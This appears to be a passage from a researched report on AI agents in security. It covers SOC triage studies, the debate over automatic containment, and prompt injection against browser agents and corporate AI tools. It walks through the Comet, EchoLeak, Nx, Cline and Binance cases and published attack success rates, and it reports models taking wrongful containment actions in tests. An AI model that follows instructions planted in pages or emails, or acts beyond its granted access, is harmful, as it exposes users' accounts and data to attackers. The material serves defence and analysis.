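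| Study | Design | Who ran it | Speed with the agent | Accuracy with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bono | 167 analysts in three random groups, 25 emails each | Microsoft, testing its own product | 6.5 times as many malicious emails found per minute | 88% of malicious emails found, against 79% without it |
| Cloud Security Alliance | 148 participants, two alerts | The alliance and Dropzone AI, which sells the agent | 45% and 61% faster | 97% and 85% correct, against 68% and 63% without it |
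| Banstola and colleagues | 108 real tickets, six analysts | Researchers testing an agent they built | An estimated 30 to 50% less time for the heaviest users | Not measured |

Most of the gain in Microsoft's trial came from shortening the queue. The figure of 6.5 assumes that the agent closes every email it considers harmless and that people look only at the rest. Only about 12% of the reported emails were malicious, so an analyst working at the same speed would find about eight times as many malicious emails per minute in a queue that contained only those. One group of analysts got the emails in the agent's order but didn't know that an agent was involved. By comparing this group with the one that saw the agent's verdicts, Bono attributes 83% of the gain to the queue and 17% to the verdicts and explanations. When analysts had to go through all 25 emails, those with the agent took 11% less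 time, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The headline figures also apply only to a perfect agent, because Microsoft's made no mistakes on the 93 emails in the sample. In the company's larger internal tests, its precision and recall were closer to 80%, which would reduce the gain in speed from 6.5 times to five. Analysts would raise far fewer false alarms than without the agent, but would find 70% of malicious emails instead of 79%. After adjusting for experience, Bono estimates a loss of four percentage points, which is not statistically significant, and concludes that the agent speeds up analysts without reducing protection. That conclusion is too strong, because the trial was designed to test whether recall stayed within about three points of the manual level, and the estimate falls just outside that range.

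Bono also deliberately changed some of the agent's verdicts to test whether people would catch its mistakes. When the agent labelled a malicious email harmless, analysts who saw the verdict missed the threat 46% of the time, compared with 17% for the control group. Bono takes this as a reason not to have people review emails the agent dismisses. It is also a reason to check those dismissals another way, such as by giving a random sample to analysts who can't see the verdict.

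The Dropzone study reported the clearest improvement in accuracy, but it used only two alerts and gives little evidence of how well people perform when the agent is wrong. Cloud Security Alliance (2025) announced the results jointly with the agent's seller. More help doesn't always improve judgement. In a small user study, *ContextBuddy* (2025), one round of AI guidance raised accuracy from 65.4% to 86.5%, but accuracy was 65.4% again when participants got repeated guidance. They always did that part last, so tiredness may explain some of the drop.

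The university study is the best evidence of what analysts do with an agent's work on real alerts. Analysts reused at least part of the agent's text in 91% of tickets but agreed with its verdict in only 67%. In 34 of the 108 tickets, they deleted its recommended action without recommending another. The agent often lacked local knowledge. For example, it was unsure about 15 alerts from a tool that makes a private machine reachable over the internet, but analysts closed them as harmless because they knew students often use it.

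Analysts ran only three tickets through the agent in the first four weeks. The researchers then had it attach screenshots of the pages it had consulted, which let analysts check its claims without repeating the lookups. Analysts ran another 105 tickets over the next two months. The estimate of time saved is less reliable than these counts, because it relies on analysts' own reports of how long the work took by hand, and they chose which tickets to give the agent.

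### How often agents miss attacks

Benchmarks measure an agent's own decisions. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025), an early example from a team that included several Microsoft employees, contained 7,542 questions about security logs. The best model scored 0.606. But an agent investigating an alert has to decide what to search and when to stop, without a question specifying what to look for.

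*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested that decision on a sample of 1,247 alerts from recordings of a staged four-day attack. The attacker had caused 225 of them. The researchers, from two US universities and Google, tried five common agent designs with the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from April 2025. All five missed at least 40% of the attack alerts, and the worst missed 70%.

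The simplest design, which made up to three searches and then decided, did best overall. Two others reviewed their own decisions and introduced more mistakes than they corrected. One corrected 16 and introduced 79, and the other corrected 25 and introduced 132. About a third of missed attacks came from investigations in which no search found anything. The agents tended to treat an empty result as a sign that the alert was harmless, when they might have searched the wrong machine or hour.

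Tsegai and colleagues then designed an agent with three roles. One model gathers evidence and proposes a verdict. A second challenges the verdict without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a third decides. Closing an alert requires stronger evidence than passing it to a person. This agent missed seven of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%). It took about 13 seconds and cost 11 cents per alert.

The extra roles seem to have reduced false alarms more than missed attacks. On a subset of 300 alerts, the first role alone caught 93% of the attacks, the same share as all three together, and used less than a fifth of the tokens. However, 9% of the alerts it passed on were harmless, compared with 2% for the full design. Much of the improvement over the five common designs therefore probably came from how the agent gathered and recorded evidence.

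These results mostly concern the early, noisy part of an attack, since 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of website scanning. The agent missed all three alerts from another kind of scan and one of the two alerts in which the attacker gained higher privileges. In a second test attack that included later stages, it caught 19 of 20 attack alerts.

Attacks are also much rarer in most centres than in the benchmark. The agent passed on 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, or 1.2%. With the same error rates, at a centre that gets 10,000 alerts a day, ten of them from attackers, it would pass on nearly all ten, along with about 117 harmless ones. Investigating them at 30 minutes each would take about 63 hours a day. That is far less work than reading all 10,000 alerts, but it would still occupy eight analysts.

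There is little direct evidence on whether agents are more accurate than people. *SIR-Bench* (2026) reports that an agent caught 97.1% of 475 real incidents and correctly rejected 73.4% of 319 false alarms. It says experienced analysts typically catch 85 to 90% of real incidents and reject 70 to 80% of false alarms. The analyst figures come from general operational data, not from people working on the same cases, so the comparison is only rough.

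### A three-hour intruder

In the fastest ARTEX attacks, intruders gained privileged access in under three hours. If the architecture firm's intruder needed three hours and set off the 2:10 alert at the start, they would gain privileged access at 5:10.

| | People alone | Agent investigates, person approves | Agent investigates, action approved in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting in the queue and investigating | 75 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
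| Waiting for approval | 120 minutes | 120 minutes | None |
| Laptop cut off at | 5:25 | 4:20 | 2:20 |

Without the agent, the alert waits 45 minutes in the queue, the investigation takes 30 minutes and approval takes two hours, so the firm acts 15 minutes after the intruder finishes. The agent saves 65 minutes, so the firm acts 50 minutes before the intruder finishes. Approval then takes up 92% of the response time, and a faster agent could save at most another ten minutes.

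If the first alert came an hour into the intrusion, the 50-minute margin would disappear and the firm would again be too late. An intruder can also copy files long before reaching the final goal. If the firm had instead kept its analysts and cut the wait for approval to 15 minutes, it would have acted at 3:40, earlier than with the agent. A company that buys an investigation agent but still has to wake a manager for permission may therefore gain less than one that changes who can give permission.

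### The argument over automatic containment

Removing the wait means letting software act before a person has looked. In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, David Chismon, a chief technology officer there, argued against doing this freely. According to Martin, one of his main reasons was that defensive work often lacks the clear signal of success that an attacker's tool gets. Another was that a failed defence can take down the systems it was supposed to protect, while a failed attack usually does the attacker little harm. Chismon concluded that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it.

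Tests support the worry about wrongful shutdowns. *OpenSec* (2026) tested four models on 40 simulated incidents each, with misleading evidence included. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 acted in all 40 and took at least one wrong action in 33. It had checked trusted evidence about the target before only 37.5% of its actions. All four models identified the real threat when they acted, so their problem was a lack of restraint. The instructions listed every containment tool with examples of its use, which may have encouraged the models to use them, and newer models may be more careful.

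An attacker could take advantage of that lack of restraint. The attacker writes some of the text in logs and emails, and can use it for prompt injection or to create a false trail. If an agent disconnects every machine that shows certain signs, an attacker could fake those signs on an essential machine and trick the agent into causing an outage. Wide access makes this worse, because an agent that can disable any account is as valuable to an intruder as an administrator's password.

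Those who favour automatic containment accept these dangers and propose to limit what the agent can do. Managers can decide in advance which reversible actions need no further approval. The architecture firm might let its agent cut off up to three laptops an hour, for 30 minutes at a time, but never a server. The hourly cap matters because cutting off 500 laptops at once would stop the business, even though cutting off a single laptop is easy to reverse. Software outside the model should enforce these limits, as it should the scope of a penetration test.

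Another protection is to limit what each part of the system can do. The agent that reads logs doesn't need permission to change anything, and the part that acts may need only one or two permissions. According to Darktrace, a security company, the NCSC's guidance recommends giving each agent its own identity, limiting its permissions, monitoring it and keeping the ability to intervene.

A person can review each action afterwards. If nobody confirms the threat within 30 minutes, the laptop reconnects automatically, or stays disconnected if the firm considers an intruder worse than a lost hour of work. The review is useful only if the reviewer looks at the evidence independently. In Microsoft's trial, analysts often accepted an agent's verdict when it wrongly classified an email as harmless, although they were not significantly more likely to accept its false alarms.

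Whether to act first depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose that stopping a real intrusion saves a company £100,000. If cutting off a laptop by mistake costs £200, acting at once is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real intrusion is above about 0.2%. If cutting off a server by mistake costs £50,000, the chance has to be above 33%.

The NCSC's framework for judging such actions covers their reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Acting on a single laptop carries little risk by most of these criteria, while acting on the server that logs everyone in carries high risk by nearly all of them. Pre-approving actions on laptops therefore seems justified, even if the agent is often wrong. For critical servers, it makes more sense to have someone on call who can decide within minutes. Chismon is more cautious and advises organisations to start with low-risk uses, such as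 summarising threat reports for human analysts.

### The NCSC's November advice

On 24 November 2026 the NCSC published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, its advice on automated attacks, in response to a rise it had seen in such attacks since September. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that some of the attacks caused downtime, while others left a foothold for agents or people to use later.

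The advice stresses ordinary measures because the attackers were exploiting ordinary weaknesses. The NCSC said good basic practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Agents search exhaustively with little effort, so within minutes they can find a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. In *Cyber chief*, a separate warning the same month, the NCSC blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed.

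Basic measures also avoid the problem of slow approval. If the architecture firm had deleted the stolen key or closed the unused account beforehand, nobody would have had to make a decision at 2:10 a.m. Agents can help with this work during working hours, when a mistake is easier to notice and correct.

Martin reports that the agency finds current attack harnesses easy to detect, which also helps defenders for now, though the agency warns that later ones may be built for stealth.

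### Cyber Shield and the shortage of responders

The NCSC also plans a national system of defensive agents called Cyber Shield. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* describes pairs of agents working across critical infrastructure, with "red" agents looking for weaknesses and "blue" agents defending against attacks in real time. The organisations that own the systems would keep control of the agents.

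The plan has six parts, which vary greatly in difficulty. One of them, scanning British networks for weaknesses, already happens in some form. Futurescot also lists blocking known malicious domains across the country, sharing warnings between organisations, and agents that owners can trust to change live systems safely. Blocking a domain is simple and can be reversed centrally. Chismon calls the problem of changing live systems unsolved, and fully autonomous repair doesn't exist yet.

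Computer Weekly reports that the agents are meant to be able to work without human intervention, which is hard to reconcile with Chismon's view that a person must answer for each action. The agency seems to expect that research will eventually make such autonomy safe. It has promised a research agenda but given no timeline for the system. A critic quoted by SecurityWeek doubts that defence will reach machine speed in practice, because many important organisations still use old systems and patch them slowly.

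Companies that suffer an intrusion may struggle to get expert help. *Cyberattack responders are booked up as agentic AI attacks surge* (Hogg, 2026) reports that several victims of attacks involving AI phoned Greg Davison over one weekend in November. Davison then tried specialist response firms, but they had no room for more work. This is one person's experience, but a shortage could develop quickly. If a response firm has ten teams and each incident takes a team five days, the firm can handle two new incidents a day. If three a day arrive, 14 clients will be waiting after two weeks, and the next one will wait a week for help. If agents cut each case to four days, the backlog would grow half as fast.

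## Browser agents misled by the pages they read

Agents in a security operations centre read some attackers' text in logs and emails. A browser agent reads strangers' text on nearly every page, and it acts inside accounts where its user is already logged in. Anyone who writes a web page can therefore try to take over the agent without breaking into any system.

### From page to click

Suppose a patient asks a browser agent to move a dental appointment to the following week. The harness opens the dentist's website and can give the model either text extracted from the page, with a numbered list of links, buttons and form fields, or a screenshot. The extracted text lists exactly which buttons exist, but it may include material the patient can't see, such as hidden form fields. A screenshot is closer to what a person sees, but the model has to work out where to click.

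From there the agent works in the same loop as a coding agent. The model outputs a command to click button 14 or a point in the image, and the harness clicks and sends back the changed page. Moving the appointment might take a dozen rounds.

The agent can act as the patient without a password because it works in the browser where the patient is logged in. When someone logs in, the website gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with every later request to identify the user. The site therefore treats the agent's clicks as the patient's. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* presents this as an advantage, because the agent can use internal dashboards and supplier portals that have no connector. But unless the harness limits it, a hijacked agent can also reach every site where the user is still logged in.

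### Instructions and pages in one channel

The patient's request and the dentist's page reach the model in the same prompt, with only labels to tell them apart. A well-written database program, by contrast, sends commands and data separately, so the database can't run the data as a command.

A model trained to ignore every instruction on a page couldn't do many ordinary tasks. The dentist's page may tell visitors to open their bookings and choose a new time, and the agent has to follow those instructions. It must therefore judge whether an instruction helps with the patient's request, and an attacker will write a malicious instruction that seems to help.

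Browsers have long enforced the same-origin policy, which stops one website's code from reading another website's content. A malicious page in one tab can't read the user's mail in another, but an agent that can read both tabs can carry information between them. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) examined seven browsers with built-in agents and found that they gave the agent very different amounts of access. According to the University of Washington, four of the seven created ways round the policy, and the researchers successfully attacked one as a demonstration.

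### The Comet disclosure

The browser maker Brave found the best-known early case in July 2025, when it was developing its own browser agent and examining competitors' products. One was Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity. Chaikin and Sahib explain in *Agentic Browser Security* that when a user asked for a summary of a page, Comet passed part of the page to its model without distinguishing that text from the user's request.

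For their demonstration, the researchers placed instructions in a Reddit comment. A user opened the page and asked Comet to summarise it. Without any further action by the user, the agent looked up the user's email address in their Perplexity account, requested a one-time login code, opened the user's webmail to read the code, and posted the address and the code in a reply to the comment. The comment's writer could then take over the account.

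The websites had little reason to intervene, because Reddit was accepting a comment from a logged-in member and the webmail service was showing a message to the account holder.

Perplexity produced a first fix two days after Brave's report of 25 July, but Brave found the next day that it was incomplete. By 13 August the flaw appeared to be gone. Brave published its account a week later, then added that further tests showed the flaw was still not fully fixed. In October Brave disclosed a related attack through screenshots, which used text too faint for people to notice but readable by the agent, according to PPC Land. A fix that covered only extracted text would not have stopped this attack.

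Brave stood to gain from embarrassing Perplexity, a rival, but Perplexity acknowledged the vulnerability. Sahib argues in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that later disclosures showed the problem was industry-wide, and says that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in its browser, ChatGPT Atlas.

### Anthropic's tests of Claude for Chrome

Within a week of Brave's disclosure, Anthropic began a trial of Claude for Chrome, a browser extension now called Claude in Chrome, with 1,000 paying users. Unusually, it published how often attacks on the extension worked. *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (Anthropic, 2025) describes 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one successful attack, an email claiming to be from the user's employer asked for messages to be deleted, and the agent deleted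 them without checking. With the safeguards on, the agent identified the email as suspicious.

The safeguards cut the rate from 35.7% to zero on a separate set of four browser-specific attack types. The difference between zero and 11.2% shows how much the rate depends on which attacks the testers include. Anthropic ran all these tests with the agent set to act without asking. By default, the extension asked before risky actions such as purchases, so an attentive user would probably have stopped some of the attacks.

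The software developer Simon Willison still considered 11.2% a catastrophic failure rate (Willison (2025)) and doubted that it was a good idea to release such agents without completely reliable protection.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported much better results against an adaptive automated attacker that combined known techniques and made 100 attempts in each test environment. Against Claude Opus 4.5, 8.0% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and 1.4% succeeded with the newest safeguards. Anthropic wrote that even a rate of about 1% was a meaningful risk and that the problem was far from solved.

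The attack success rate was much higher than 1.4% when Anthropic later tested Opus 4.5 against stronger attacks from professional red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic reported that these attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time without safeguards and 16.7% with the best safeguards from November 2025. The safeguards blocked more than four-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded in the first test, but only about a twentieth in the second. Anthropic also changed other settings, so the stronger attacks may not explain the whole difference.

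### One attempt and a hundred attempts

If an attack has a 1% chance of working each time, the chance that 100 independent attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 63%. That chance is just under 10% for ten attempts and 95% for 300.

Real attack attempts are not independent, because some tasks resist almost every attack while others are compromised repeatedly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from the security company Gray Swan, in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time at the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been 38% within ten and 99% within 100.

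Developers report attack success rates for both single and repeated attempts because attackers work in different ways. Someone who sends the same email to 10,000 people whose agents read their mail gets one attempt at each, so a single-attempt success rate of 1% would mean about 100 hijacked agents. A spy who wants one official's mail can keep sending new versions, so the rate over many attempts matters more, although each failure gives someone a chance to notice the attack.

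An attack success rate measured on single attempts can look tolerable even when the agent offers little protection against a persistent attacker. When Opus 4.6 controlled a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. The chance of at least one success by the 200th attempt was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them, VentureBeat reports.

### Rates published in 2026

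Most of the figures for browser agents describe Anthropic's models. Anthropic reports rates separately for browsing, coding and other kinds of work, and VentureBeat notes that other developers don't.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports safety tests on 129 simulated browser tasks, with ten attempts to mislead the model in each. Without extra safeguards, 3.7% of attempts succeeded, compared with 31.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. With filters on incoming pages and a check on outgoing actions, none of the 1,290 attempts succeeded.

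The successes without safeguards came from only 11 of the 129 tasks. Roughly four in ten attempts on those 11 tasks succeeded, so an attacker who found a weak spot could exploit it fairly reliably. If every attempt had had an independent 3.7% chance of success, about 40 tasks would have had at least one successful attack.

The result of zero may understate the risk. If 2% of similar tasks were vulnerable, a sample of 129 would still include none of them about 7% of the time. The attacks were also probably out of date. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, explains that the attacks in its browser test came from work on the older Opus 4.7 and that Anthropic reused them on later models. If the July test also reused attacks from that work, its attackers could adapt to Opus 4.7 but not to Opus 5 or its new safeguards.

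Two other sets of tests use Gray Swan's tools or attacks and help fill the gap. One lets an automated attacker refine its attacks on an agent that controls a computer through its graphical interface. The other is a fixed collection of attacks from public competitions, which covers coding, tool use and computer use but not browsers specifically.

| Test | Agent | Number of attempts | Could the attacker adapt? | Successful attacks |
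|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser tasks, July | Opus 5 with safeguards | 10 on each of 129 tasks | Probably only to an older model | None |
| Computer use, July | Opus 5 with filters | 200 on each of 14 tasks | Yes | 0.25% of attempts, all in one task |
| Competition attacks, July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | No | 3.1% |
| Competition attacks, July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | No | 20.0% |
| Competition attacks, September | Fable 5.1 | 1 | No | 0.1% |
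| Competition attacks, September | Fable 5.1 | 15 | No | 1.0% |
| Competition attacks, September | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 15 | No | 9.2% |

In the September results, Gemini 3.7 Flash did best among the non-Anthropic models, most of which had rates between 24% and 53% after 15 attempts. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without safeguards specific to prompt injection, while the other models may have had some, so the comparison doesn't obviously favour Anthropic.

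Gray Swan's additions to the collection between July and September included nine scenarios. Over the same period, Opus 5's rate after 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8%. The test setup also changed, but the rise is another reason to treat each figure as specific to the set of attacks used.

OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6 found few failures when attacks came directly through the chat and more when they came through tools or outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Browser agents mostly face these indirect attacks.

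Outside researchers have had more success against finished products. In June the security company LayerX tested AI browsers including Atlas and Comet (Mascellino, 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*). All six tools leaked data, and most of their makers had not fixed the problem by the end of the month (Horne, 2026, *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach*). LayerX designed the attack itself, and the test predates Opus 5. The result counts products that failed, so it isn't comparable with a success rate per attempt.

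Models have kept improving since then, though not in every respect. Opus 5.5, released in September, matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). But according to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), it was more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in text that users paste in themselves. Pasted text arrives as part of the user's own message, so a model that has learned to distrust web pages may still trust it. Anthropic's cheaper Haiku 5.5 also became much better at ignoring hidden commands (Pogorelec, *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, 2026). That matters because companies tend to use cheap models for repetitive work on large numbers of pages.

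### No confirmed thefts

The Comet, LayerX and University of Washington attacks were all demonstrations. There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a criminal using prompt injection to steal from an ordinary person through a browser agent. Similarly, researchers rather than victims revealed EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft's enterprise copilot.

The lack of known victims is only weak evidence that the attacks are rare. A website's records would show the agent's clicks as those of the logged-in user, and someone who lost money might blame a stolen password. Anthropic says the attacks it collects for training include some from real-world monitoring, which suggests that people outside the laboratory are attempting them. ITPro reports that analysts at the research firm Gartner thought the danger serious enough to advise companies to ban AI browsers.

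### Defences and their costs

Training is the defence that users notice least. Developers show a model simulated pages that contain attacks and reward it for carrying on with the user's task. Anthropic adds each new successful attack to its training data. The drop from 31.5% to 3.7% between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 was measured without any outside filter, so changes to the model can make a large difference. But an overly cautious model may refuse harmless directions, such as the dentist's instructions for changing a booking.

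Filters examine page content before the model acts on it. When a filter in Claude in Chrome detects a likely attack, it warns the model to treat the text with suspicion and, if necessary, check with the user. Another classifier compares each proposed action with the user's original request and blocks actions that don't match. These checks can raise false alarms. If a classifier wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless actions, about 18% of 40-step tasks will be wrongly blocked at least once.

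Asking for confirmation lets the user check sensitive actions before the agent takes them. Chaikin and Sahib recommend that an agent always ask before sending an email. A prompt before the agent posted its Reddit reply could have stopped the Comet attack at the last step, if the user had read the reply. But each prompt takes time, and people who see many of them stop reading them. Claude in Chrome now approves actions that its classifier labels safe, and users have to change a setting to approve each action themselves. This is more convenient, but if the classifier wrongly labels an action safe, the agent may carry it out on a website before anyone sees it.

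Limits on sites and accounts reduce what a hijacked agent can do. Anthropic's pilot blocked financial sites, and companies can restrict the current extension to approved domains. A user can also give the agent a separate browser profile that is logged in only to the accounts it needs. These limits also prevent legitimate tasks, such as paying a bill or comparing two bank accounts. Approving only reputable sites doesn't keep out hostile text, because Reddit and webmail contain messages from strangers.

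Stricter designs prevent untrusted text from choosing actions. Suppose a user wants the delivery date from a shop's email added to a calendar. One model sees only this request and sets the plan in advance: open the shop's latest email, extract a date, create a calendar entry. A second model reads the email but has no tools and can return only a date. If the email contains an attack, the worst result is a wrong date in the calendar. The email cannot make the system forward the user's mail, because the plan has no step for that.

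Microsoft's FIDES, mentioned in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, controls how information flows through an agent. It labels data from untrusted sources, and software outside the model can refuse a sensitive action that depends on that data.

These designs give up much of an agent's flexibility. The dentist's site might require the patient to choose a reason for the change, which nobody could have put in the plan. If the agent is allowed to answer the new question, the page influences its next action; otherwise, the agent has to stop and ask the patient. Strict designs therefore suit predictable jobs better than open-ended browsing.

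### Can design rule out the harm?

Nolan (2025) reports that OpenAI thinks some attacks on AI browsers are likely to remain possible, and OpenAI itself calls prompt injection an open challenge. On this view, developers can only keep finding and fixing attacks, as they do with fraud. Willison (2026) agrees that training has made attacks much harder but would not use an agent where a hijack could do irreversible damage. One assistant withstood 6,000 attempts, but Willison said this did not guarantee that it would withstand a more sophisticated attacker. Even if future attackers were no more skilled, 6,000 failed attempts would be compatible with a success rate of one in 2,000.

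Opus 4.5's safeguards looked strong until the attacks improved. That is a reason to doubt The Decoder's suggestion, made after the Opus 5 results, that Anthropic might have solved the problem for browsers.

Others want the browser itself to block the most damaging consequences. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents. If an agent summarising a Reddit page can't open webmail, the Comet attack fails however persuasive the comment is. This protection doesn't depend on anyone having seen the attack before, which is an advantage over training and filters.

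But such a rule blocks only the actions it covers. An agent with access only to a shop's website could still order the wrong product because of a false review. Some users will also want the combination that a rule forbids, such as reading a booking number in their mail and entering it on an airline's site. If the rule makes exceptions for useful tasks like this, an attacker can disguise an attack as one of them.

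Better training and limits on an agent's accounts and actions work best together, because even a very low success rate produces victims at scale. Suppose one page in 10,000 contains an attack, and 1% of those attacks work. Someone whose agent reads 50 pages a day would expect one hijack in about 55 years, but a developer with a million such users would expect 50 a day. Training can reduce that number, while limits can reduce the harm from each hijack, so that a user gets a misleading summary rather than having their mailbox stolen. For payments, deletions and other actions that are hard to reverse, a fixed limit or a confirmation step is worth the inconvenience, even with a model that has passed every published test.

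## A company's own AI tools used against it

A company's internal assistants and coding agents can often access more than a browser agent can, sometimes including credentials for live systems. An outsider who can steer one of these tools can use its access rights and may not need to steal a password.

### The confused deputy

In software security, this problem is called a confused deputy: a program has rights that the person directing it lacks, and that person gets it to misuse them. The programmer Norm Hardy described the classic case in 1988. A company let its customers use a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form computers can run. The compiler could write to a protected folder because it kept usage statistics there, and the company's billing records were in the same folder. A customer who told the compiler to save output under the billing file's name could destroy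 records they had no right to touch, because the operating system checked only whether the compiler could write to the folder.

Hardy's customer controlled only a file name, but an AI agent takes instructions in ordinary language and may find them in any text it reads, so there are many more ways to confuse it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies use the example of a company that gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent relies on, then uses the agent's rights to change contracts and approve payments. The logs record permitted actions by a trusted agent, so nobody notices for some time.

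### EchoLeak: an email that Copilot could obey

In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their mail, files and chats. In the attack, an outsider sent an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked a question on a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. It could then follow the email's instructions and produce an answer that, as soon as it appeared on the screen, sent internal data to the outsider's server without the employee clicking anything.

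The data Copilot could have leaked depended on the employee's own access, which might have ranged from a holiday rota for a trainee to the terms of a takeover for a finance director.

No abuse of the flaw is known. Microsoft rated it critical but said it had affected no customers. That claim is somewhat credible because Microsoft runs the service and could search its records for signs of an attack, though outsiders couldn't check the result. Aim had reported the flaw in January, about five months before the disclosure. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, so companies had nothing to install.

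The repair closed this route, but Copilot still has to read outsiders' mail and confidential files together because employees want answers that draw on both. A company could keep outside mail out of any search that touches confidential files, but Copilot then couldn't compare a supplier's offer with the existing contract.

### Nx: malicious code that called the developer's AI tools

Nx, a free tool for building and testing software, had about four million downloads a week in August 2025. On 26 August an attacker who had stolen a publishing credential released altered versions of it, which stayed available for a few hours. Installing one ran the attacker's code, which collected passwords and keys and looked for AI coding tools from Anthropic, Google and Amazon. If the code found one, it started the tool and asked it to search the machine for files likely to hold secrets. It then used the victim's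 own account to publish what it had collected on GitHub, a site where developers store code.

The security company Wiz counted three waves of damage, which together affected roughly 2,180 accounts and 7,200 code repositories. The first exposed the secrets of about 1,700 users. In the second, on 28 and 29 August, attackers used stolen GitHub credentials to enter another 480 accounts and make 6,700 private repositories public. The third hit a single organisation and exposed about 500 more.

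These totals include everyone harmed by the malicious versions, and the AI tools probably caused only a small part of the harm. Many of the machines had no AI tool, and some of the models refused the request. Ordinary code in the same package stole the GitHub credentials that made the second wave possible.

Nx is also an imperfect example of a confused deputy, because the malicious code already ran with the developer's rights and could open the same files as the coding tool. The attacker gained the use of a model's judgement, which can guess that a file called "old-server-notes" contains a password. The malware could also leave out most of its search logic, giving security software less to recognise.

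The package registry removed the altered versions, and GitHub took down the pages of stolen data within hours, though anyone could have copied those pages by then. Nx's developers switched to a publishing method that doesn't use a long-lived credential. Victims had to cancel each stolen key themselves, and the second wave reached accounts whose owners hadn't yet done so.

### Coding agents and add-ons in 2026

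A February 2026 attack on Cline, a popular open-source coding agent, was closer to Hardy's original case. Cline's developers used an AI agent to sort bug reports, which anyone could submit. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that an attacker could use text in a report to steer this agent and, through it, obtain the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline. Khan made the flaw public on 9 February. The developers tried to cancel the exposed credentials, but one still worked.

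On 17 February somebody used it to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program, which developers downloaded about 4,000 times in roughly eight hours. The damage was slight because the only unwanted change was that it installed OpenClaw, a different AI agent that is not malicious. The same route could have delivered the kind of code that went out with Nx. Cline's developers withdrew the version, cancelled the remaining credential and, like the Nx team, stopped using long-lasting credentials for publishing.

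OpenClaw's add-ons, known as skills, are packages of instructions, sometimes with code, that teach an agent a new task. In early 2026 the company Koi Security examined 2,857 skills in OpenClaw's public marketplace and found that 341 of them, or 12%, were malicious. Nearly all came from a single campaign to get password-stealing software onto users' machines. The figure doesn't show how many people installed them, but it is a high share for a marketplace that users might treat like an app shop. A skill's instructions also carry more authority with an agent than a web page's do, because the user chose to install the skill.

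### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean hacking group, and North Korea denied it. Binance published its initial findings on 3 November. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) and *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (AsiaOne, 2026) give this sequence of events.

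- June: an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets, which store and trade its cryptocurrency, downloaded a tampered developer tool after clicking on a search advertisement. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials. By then the attackers knew what the engineer and some colleagues did.
- September: a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, went through interviews with a company that didn't exist. The interviewers set a coding assignment, and the engineer downloaded it onto a work computer. It contained malware that Binance's security software didn't detect.
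- 20 October: working from that computer, the attackers used an internal AI tool to gain control of two wallet developers' machines. One belonged to the engineer from June and held a token, a digital key that let its holder install new programs on Binance's systems.
- 29 October: the attackers used the token from the other developer's machine to install a program and start the theft. The first transfers left at 20:05 UTC and the last at 23:56.

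Binance had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total, by 3 November, and promised to cover customers' losses. It rebuilt the AI tool, its access controls and the affected wallet system, replaced the infected computers and cancelled engineers' credentials.

### What Binance reported and what others inferred

Binance's first statement, *Security Incident Update*, published on 30 October, mentioned a compromised laptop but no AI tool. The report published four days later did mention one, which soon became the main focus of some of the coverage.

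| Statement | How well supported |
|---|---|
| The attackers used an internal AI tool to help them reach two developers' machines | Binance reported it, in an initial account |
| The tool had access that the second engineer lacked | Plausible, since Binance rebuilt its access controls, but unconfirmed |
| The attackers used the tool to take control of the wallets | Doubtful, because the theft came nine days later and used a stolen token |
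| Employees' use of AI to write code caused the theft | Nothing in the reported sequence supports it |
| An AI agent planned or carried out the theft | Binance reported no evidence of it |

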